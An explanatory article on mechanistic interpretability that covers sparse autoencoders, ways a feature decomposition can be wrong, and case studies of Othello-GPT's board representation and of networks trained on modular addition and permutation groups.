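# How interpretability researchers detect and revise wrong feature decompositions

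## What a feature decomposition is and how it can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. Engineers design the training process, but training itself produces the procedure the network follows, encoded in a very large set of numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering this procedure as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. When a test fails, the researchers have either misdescribed a part or divided the network in the wrong places. A wrong division is hard to notice because the resulting parts can still look meaningful.

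### Activations, features and probes

A network processes an input in layers. The state of the computation at any stage is a list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations in terms of directions and angles.

Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers work on each position separately. The residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to, connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that rotating this vector, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The choice of coordinates for the residual stream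 is therefore arbitrary. This is not true of neurons, the hidden units of an MLP layer, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one individually. That makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". An exact definition has proved difficult. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would admit mixtures like "cat plus car". Requiring that humans understand the property would exclude whatever a network has discovered and people have not. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own. A feature decomposition is then a proposal for writing an activation *x* as a combination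 of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is that feature's strength on the current input, and *b* is a constant offset. The proposal relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that features correspond to directions and that their contributions add up.

Researchers can look for a particular property with a probe, a small classifier trained to read that property from activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. If the activations on cat-related inputs average [0.8, 0, 0.35], the direction from zero to that point is a candidate "cat" direction, and researchers can score a new activation by how far it extends in that direction.

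A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it, or the probe may have detected something correlated with it. So researchers also intervene by changing an activation, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a useful decomposition as one where researchers can say when each feature is active, the effects of changing a feature agree with that description, and the features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. Even an intervention can mislead, because changing an activation along a direction that mixes two features changes both.

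### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons were the natural parts to try first. Many turned out to be polysemantic, responding to seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a vision neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in their own small language model they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this view of neurons, arguing that most do have one central concept. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers that work important and somewhat overhyped.

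The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in the features it overlaps with. If features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs), overlapping features are rarely active together, and the network can filter out the faint signals.

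Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

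However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

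If superposition does hold, the task is to find a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list *z* of strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

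Here *E* and *D* are learned matrices, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is a direction in the learned dictionary. An entry of the dictionary is a latent, a word that keeps open whether it matches any real feature. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths in *z*, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues applied this to an MLP layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

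Later designs enforce sparsity more directly:

- TopK, the method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU, which *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) sets beside the ordinary ReLU, zeroes every value that does not exceed a learned positive threshold.

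Two numbers usually summarize the result. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A value of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Researchers can also feed the reconstruction back into the model and see how much its predictions suffer. Sharkey and colleagues report that a dictionary of 16 million latents, inserted into GPT-4 in this way, left it predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

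### Why good reconstruction can hide the wrong features

Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and two true features, "tree" along (1, 0) and "sidewalk" along (0, 1). An input with tree at strength 3 and sidewalk at strength 1 produces the activation (3, 1). A researcher who sees only the activation can rebuild it from the true directions, but also as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) or as 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0). If strengths may be negative, any two directions that do not lie on the same line can rebuild every point in the plane. Forbidding negative strengths, as an SAE does, rules out some pairs but leaves infinitely many with an explained variance of 1.

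Reconstruction alone can't identify the true directions, so the choice depends on sparsity. If trees and sidewalks mostly appear separately, the data lie mostly along the two axes, and the true directions need one active latent where other pairs often need two. When the two features often appear together, the sparsity penalty can favor the wrong directions. For an activation of (1, 1), the true dictionary has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Adding a unit-length latent along the diagonal reduces the penalty to √2, about 1.41, and reduces L0 on that input from two to one. Training then favors a merged "sidewalktree", the word that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine for someone whose window looks out on both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably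 separate them without further assumptions.

Peng and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity is limited under three conditions: every activation is a sum of at most *K* features, the feature directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable, and all combinations of *K* features occur with sufficient variety. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reconstruct the activations exactly with fewer active entries, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. The true features are therefore identifiable in principle, if the data are varied enough and features are in fact directions.

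Knowing the right feature directions may not determine how strongly each feature is active. Suppose five features form a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If the ones at 0° and 144° are both active at strength 1, their sum is exactly the feature at 72° at strength 0.62. The activation can therefore be decomposed into two features or one, and here the sparser decomposition is wrong. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) includes the classical condition for avoiding this ambiguity, which is that a code with at most *m* active entries is unique if the smallest linearly dependent set of directions has more than 2*m* members. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition guarantees uniqueness in the pentagon only when at most one feature is active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for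 some SAE dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same accuracy while activating different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs.

Researchers can't easily measure how much this matters on a real network, because nobody knows its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. When feature frequencies varied realistically, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features at an explained variance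 of around 0.67. The equal-frequency data evidently contained enough information to find the features, but BatchTopK learned a different decomposition, and its explained variance gave little sign of the error.

### Four kinds of error

A decomposition can be wrong because researchers have misidentified the variable a latent tracks. A latent they label "French" might track accented letters instead. Either description implies that the latent activates on most French text, so typical examples will not distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by testing the latent on French text without accents or Spanish text with them.

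The training objective or setting can also produce a wrong decomposition. The merged sidewalktree latent arose because it incurred a lower L1 penalty than the true decomposition. The training data also affect which latents an SAE learns. Sharkey and colleagues describe a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them.

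Some apparent findings are artefacts, meaning patterns that the method would produce whatever the network was doing. A well-known example is the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. Suppose a single latent's correct strength is *a*. Training chooses *z* to minimize (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2, so every strength comes out too small by the same amount. A researcher could mistake this for a fact about the network. The line between an artefact and a bad setting is blurry, since a smaller λ would reduce the shrinkage. In practice, researchers can test for an artefact by checking whether the pattern would survive a change of method or appear in a random control.

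Finally, a decomposition can assume the wrong form of structure. An SAE looks for directions, and some concepts may not be directions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out what each SAE design assumes about concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept that sits between two others along the same line. TopK separates concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, so it fails when some concepts need one dimension and others need several. In their experiments, each design missed concepts that broke its assumptions, and a new design built to handle both cases recovered some of what the others missed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts SAEs with methods that treat concepts as points and each activation as a blend of a few of those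 points.

### Inside and outside the hypothesis class

A hypothesis class is the set of decompositions that a method or an investigator can propose. Suppose someone is trying to open a locked door with a ring of ten keys. If the first key fails and the seventh works, the error was inside the class, because another member of the class corrected it. If the door has a keypad and no keyhole, the error is outside the class. None of the keys will work, so the person has to consider a different kind of answer.

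For an SAE of a given design and size, the class is every dictionary and encoder of that form. Changing the penalty, the training data or the random starting point selects another member, so an error that such a change fixes can be corrected within the class. When a concept lies along a curve, researchers have to widen the class to propose the curve as one unit. As Nelson and colleagues illustrate, an SAE can cover a curved surface with many flat patches and reconstruct it well, but no single latent represents the whole curve.

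Whether the correct label was among the hypotheses depends on how broadly one defines them. Suppose a feature labeled "French" actually responds to accented letters. A linear probe could detect either property, so the correct label counts as a hypothesis if the set includes everything a linear probe could detect. An investigator who considered only languages would not have had it on their list.

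## The board state in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and the game starts with four discs on the center squares. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, then flips the trapped discs to the player's color. A player with no such move passes. A disc can change color many times during a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

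In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. The model never received the rules, the colors or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a copy trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

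Othello is useful for studying feature decompositions because researchers know what the network has to compute. The legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so researchers can check a proposed reading of the activations against the actual state of every square.

### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network, so training the network had apparently added little. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units had an error rate of 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the board representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

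They also tested whether the network used this representation. They chose a disc to flip and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output matched the altered board, repeating the adjustment at each later layer. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the model's top *N* predictions and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. The average across 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an intervention. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59).

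The interventions were strong evidence that the network computes the board state and uses it to choose moves. The evidence that this representation was nonlinear was weaker, because it depended on linear probes failing to predict one particular set of labels.

### Mine, yours and empty

Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and black's legal moves become white's if every disc changes color. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of by color. With these labels, linear probes could recover the board state almost perfectly.

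The idea came from a weekend project that Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He expected networks to store features as directions, and suspected that the non-linear probe was computing color from simpler features. To find them, he took a 30-move game and changed only the last move, which made one square, C0 in his numbering, illegal. He then copied individual neurons' activations from the original run into the altered one. Copying a single neuron's activation in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference in the model's output for C0.

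Nanda next looked at the positions where this neuron was most active. The two squares nearest C0 on one diagonal always held discs of opposite colors, but which was black and which was white depended on whose turn it was. When he multiplied the board by −1 on every other move, the nearer disc was always the opponent's and the farther one always belonged to the player to move, which makes C0 a legal move. Nanda had also seen attention heads that attended only to moves with the same parity as the current one, but he didn't recognize their significance at the time.

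Nanda then trained one color probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were highly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite. By his account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both the original paper and the later revision, had thought it was truly non-linear.

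### Why color looks non-linear

Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. For an occupied square, let *s* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. With black as +1 and white as −1, the disc's color is

c = s × t

No linear function *g* = *as* + *bt* + *k* can tell black from white. Such a function would have to be positive when *s* and *t* are both +1 or both −1, and negative when they differ. The values of *g* in the two cases where *s* and *t* match add up to 2*k*, so *k* would have to be positive. The values in the two cases where they differ also add up to 2*k*, so *k* would have to be negative as well, which is impossible.

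A small non-linear probe can compute the color, because |s + t| − 1 equals the color in all four cases and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probe did something equivalent. The formula also explains his pair of probes. When the data includes only one player's turns, *t* is fixed, so color equals *s* on black's turns and −*s* on white's.

It even roughly predicts how well a linear color probe should do. Over a full game, 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed all the colors by tossing a coin would be right about 73% of the time. The probes that Nanda and colleagues trained came close to that:

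| Probe | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0% (about 35% at most layers) |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The mine/yours probe also scores well above two weak baselines. Always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, and Li and colleagues' linear color probes scored about 73% on an untrained network.

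The interventions also became simpler. To flip or remove a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for the desired state to the residual stream at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no intervention. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 and 2.73. These results are stronger evidence for the linear account than probe accuracy is. Adding a fixed direction is much less likely to create the effect itself than gradient descent, which can try many changes to an activation until one works.

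### Where the board comes from

If the network tracks sides, some of its components should separate the two players' moves, and some attention heads do. At each step, these heads attend only to every second move, switching between odd and even moves when the turn changes. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own versions of the model in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and found that more than 99% of the heads in layers 3 and 4 were of this kind. Their probes showed the same contrast, with at most 75.8% accuracy by color and 99.5% by side.

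A disc may flip after it is placed, so the player who placed it may no longer own it. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted that direction for a flipped disc, average errors on the corresponding altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Empty squares are easier to identify, since a square is empty until someone plays there. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads.

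Models also encode discs as mine or yours when the rules of the game change. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained models on variants of Othello, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Linear mine/yours/empty probes worked on each variant. In models trained on two variants at once, directions from one game's probe could edit the model's representation of the other game's board almost as well as directions from that game's own probe.

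It is still unclear whether the new variable follows whose turn it actually is or whether the move number is odd or even. Nanda and colleagues used the odd/even rule to determine whose turn it was, but the rule fails after a forfeited turn, because the same player then moves twice in a row. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, instead replayed each game to find out who was to move. Their linear probe reached 99.37% accuracy, about the same as with the odd/even rule, so overall accuracy doesn't show which version the network follows. Comparing the two on positions after a forfeit could.

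### Endgames and other gaps

If the network works out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer where the probe got all 64 squares right and the first where applying the model's output step early gave the right set of moves. From around move 30, halfway through the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal. The probes also became less accurate late in the game.

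A possible explanation is that the network uses a shortcut. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict legal moves by knowing which squares are empty and a little about their neighbors. But the board state still affects its predictions, since interventions after move 30 cut the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest either that several circuits operate side by side, or that early layers make a rough guess which later layers refine using the board, but their experiments don't show which is right.

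Hazineh and colleagues found a more limited causal role for the board representation. They edited one layer at a time, and the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had almost no effect, even though the probes were about as accurate there as in other layers. This is compatible with the results of Nanda and colleagues, who edited every layer, including the middle ones. Hazineh and colleagues also found that probes could read the board from a one-layer model, though the model didn't appear to use it.

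The probes could also have missed a second copy of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a linear probe for each square after layer 5 and reached 99.4% accuracy. Each probe chooses among three answers by comparing three scores, and the differences between those scores depend on only two directions in the activations. The researchers removed those two directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and got 33% accuracy, which they take as chance level.

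That result is strong evidence against a second linear copy at this layer, but it doesn't rule out a copy that only a non-linear probe could read. A probe could normally beat 33% by always predicting a square's most common state, so the score presumably gives the three states equal weight.

The same paper offers independent support for the new labels. Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree, using the mine/yours/empty state of the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. The tree explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the model's probability for the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different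 pattern made the square legal. The direction of the effect is clear, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so these neurons can't be the whole mechanism.

### Splitting the directions into squares and colors

The linear account describes the board with 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. It doesn't specify how "C4 is mine" relates to "C5 is mine" or to "C4 is empty". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the 192 directions could be built from a smaller set of parts.

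They used the tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in vectors. It gives each role a vector *r* and each possible filler a vector *f*. Here the roles are squares and the fillers are the three states, which Lee and colleagues call colors for short even though they mean mine, yours and empty. Multiplying every entry of *r* by every entry of *f* gives a small matrix that binds the two together, and the sum of these matrices over all squares represents the whole board:

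B = r₁f₁ᵀ + r₂f₂ᵀ + … + r₆₄f₆₄ᵀ

In this sum, f₁ is the vector for whatever state square 1 is in, and so on.

Suppose a board has only two squares, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let "mine" be (1, 1), "yours" (−1, 1) and "empty" (0, −1), so that the first entry represents the side and the second represents whether there is a disc. If the first square is mine and the second is empty, the rows of *B* are (1, 1) and (0, −1). Multiplying the first square's vector by *B* gives the row (1, 1). The dot products of this row with the state vectors are 2 for mine, 0 for yours and −1 for empty. The highest score is for mine, so the first square is mine. The second square's scores are −1, −1 and 1, so it is empty.

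The probe learns all of these parts from Othello-GPT's activations:

1. A linear map *M* turns the 512 numbers of an activation *x* into a binding matrix *B* with 52 rows and 2 columns.
2. A square's vector, which has 52 entries, selects two numbers from *B*.
3. The probe compares those two numbers with the three color vectors and chooses the highest score, rᵀBf.

Two entries are enough for a color vector because only the differences between the three scores matter, but one entry wasn't enough for high accuracy. The 64 square vectors have only 52 dimensions, so they have to overlap, as features do in superposition.

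The tensor product probe has 56,582 parameters, with 53,248 in the map, 3,328 in the square vectors and 6 in the color vectors. The ordinary linear probe has 98,304. Lee and colleagues report about 99% accuracy for both. Cao and colleagues fitted both probes under identical conditions and got 99.20% for the tensor product probe and 99.37% for the linear one.

Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit the board. To change a square's state, they calculated the required change in *B* by multiplying the square's vector by the difference between the new and old color vectors. They then mapped that change back into activation space and added it at every layer. Errors fell almost to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. Linear probes did about as well. The researchers tried a range of editing strengths on each test case, which probably makes both methods look better than they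 are.

### A correction or a refinement

For any one square and color, the tensor product probe's score is a linear function of the activation, so each pair has an ordinary probe direction that can be calculated from *M*, *r* and *f*. Lee and colleagues calculated all 192 directions and compared them with those of linear probes they had trained separately. The match was almost perfect with 64-entry square vectors and still close with 56 entries. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) derives the same relationship by starting with a tensor product representation and constructing a linear probe from it without further training.

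The 2023 revision contradicted the earlier account by replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", though a linear probe could already have expressed the new variable. The 2026 probe keeps that variable and adds a claim about how the directions fit together, so it doesn't contradict the linear account. With 64-entry square vectors, it doesn't add that claim, because each square can have its own dimension and the probe just rewrites the linear one. Any evidence for shared structure therefore has to come from the compressed version.

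Lee and colleagues first checked whether ordinary compression would do as well as the tensor product probe. They compressed the linear probe's weights using truncated singular value decomposition. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed probe was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The comparison isn't quite even, because truncation only approximates the weights of a finished probe, while the tensor product probe was trained directly for accuracy.

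A control experiment further weakens the argument from parameters. Lee and colleagues gave each square–color pair a random vector, added up the 64 vectors for each real board position, and trained a tensor product probe on the sums. These artificial activations weren't built from shared square or color vectors, yet the probe reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network builds its board representation from square and color vectors.

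The learned square vectors provide better evidence. In the probe trained on Othello-GPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbors among the vectors were also its neighbors on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random-vector control and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen colors. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the probe design and the statistics of Othello positions, but a good part seems to come from the network.

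The individual parts are still hard to interpret because the factorization isn't unique. An opposite change to *M* can cancel a change to the color vectors, leaving every score the same. Cao and colleagues saw this when they refitted the probe from different random starting points. An angle between color vectors moved from 131.3° to 104.5° while accuracy stayed constant, so they interpreted differences between scores rather than the vectors themselves. Lee and colleagues also fitted a version that splits each square into a row vector and a column vector. This version was also accurate and could be used to edit the board.

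On the current evidence, Lee and colleagues' probe is a useful refinement of the linear account. They don't claim that Othello-GPT performs tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colors. The probe would be more than a refinement if someone showed that the network's own heads or neurons handle the square and the color separately. The list of 192 directions gives no reason to expect that.

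## Networks trained to add and to multiply permutations

Researchers can check explanations of small arithmetic networks more closely than explanations of Othello-GPT. A network that adds two whole numbers below 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run it on every one and compare the outputs with what an explanation predicts. Even so, researchers have published conflicting explanations of networks trained on the same task.

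### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 4 + 11 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized those pairs, but it answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

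They concluded that the trained network treats numbers as rotations. It places each number *t* on a circle at the angle *wt*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus and the whole number *k* is the frequency. It then combines the inputs *a* and *b* using two trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score, or logit, of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when *c* is correct.

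For 4 + 11 modulo 12 with *k* = 1, each number is 30° further around the circle than the one before. The number 4 is at 120°, with coordinates (−0.5, 0.87), and 11 is at 330°, with coordinates (0.87, −0.5). The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3.

With one circle, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, only slightly more than 2 and 4, which score 0.87. Adding a second circle with *k* = 5, where each number is 150° further around than the last, widens the gap. The total for 3 rises to 2, the totals for 2 and 4 fall to 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 5, total 1.

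The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

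### A second algorithm

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a quantity computed from *a* by one computed from *b*. Attention can do this, but it is harder for a network without attention. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it simply added the embeddings, the vectors that represent the two input numbers. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but the constant-attention network didn't behave as the rotation account predicts. Zhong and colleagues called the rotation algorithm the clock and proposed another, the pizza, for the constant-attention network.

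The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 4 + 11, which equals 3 modulo 12, the midpoint is (0.18, 0.18), which lies on a line through the center at 45°. The midpoints for 1 + 2 and 5 + 10, which also equal 3, lie on the same line, although the one for 5 + 10 is on the other side of the center. Doubling the line's angle gives 90°, the position of 3.

A network can double the angle without multiplying anything, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. For a midpoint (*x*, *y*), the new coordinates are

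|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

In the example, they are (0, 0.26). The clock produced (0, 1), which points the same way but is longer. In general, the pizza's logit is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. In 4 + 10, the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the center, which gives no information about the answer. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones are still error-prone. Using several circles can reduce these errors. The constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate with only one circle left in its embeddings and 91.4% accurate with three.

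Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. The responses should be the same in the pizza, because it uses only the sum of the embeddings, but they generally differ in the clock. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by its standard deviation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that *a* − *b* largely determines the logit, as in the pizza.

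| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The symmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that adds the embeddings first will almost always show it. The fit to the logits is more informative. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

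Without a rival formula, researchers could have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit to a noisy network. Both formulas contain cos w(a + b − c), so periodic weights are compatible with either algorithm, and removing a frequency would damage both.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention set at various levels between constant and ordinary. The networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

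### Groups, cosets and representations

The numbers modulo 12 form a group under addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, meaning that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). One element, here 0, must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it, as adding 7 undoes adding 5.

Permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of items, also form a group. Three items have six permutations. One leaves every item in place, three swap two items, and two move all three items in a cycle. The product *xy* means doing *y* first and then *x*, and the order can change the result.

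A subgroup is a smaller group within a group, such as the two permutations of three items that leave item 3 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same further permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup divide the six permutations into three pairs. If the further permutation is applied second, the permutations in each pair move item 3 to the same place. If it is applied first, they move the same item to place 3.

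A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. If the three items are the corners of an equilateral triangle centered on the origin, each permutation is a rotation or reflection that a 2 × 2 matrix describes. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, called its character, is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, 0 for a swap and −1 for a cycle of all three. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones.

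### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use representations to combine the elements of any finite group. Writing ρ(*a*) for the matrix of *a*, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs *a* and *b* into ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The neurons multiply these matrices to get ρ(*ab*).
3. The output layer gives each candidate *c* the character of *abc*⁻¹ as its logit.

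If *c* is the correct answer, *abc*⁻¹ changes nothing and its character is the highest possible. In the triangle example, the correct answer scores 2 and every other permutation scores 0 or −1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the character is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the clock is a special case.

The main test was a network with one hidden layer that multiplied permutations of five items, which form the 120-element group S₅. The characters of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the neurons' activations. Removing the directions for the larger of the two representations raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

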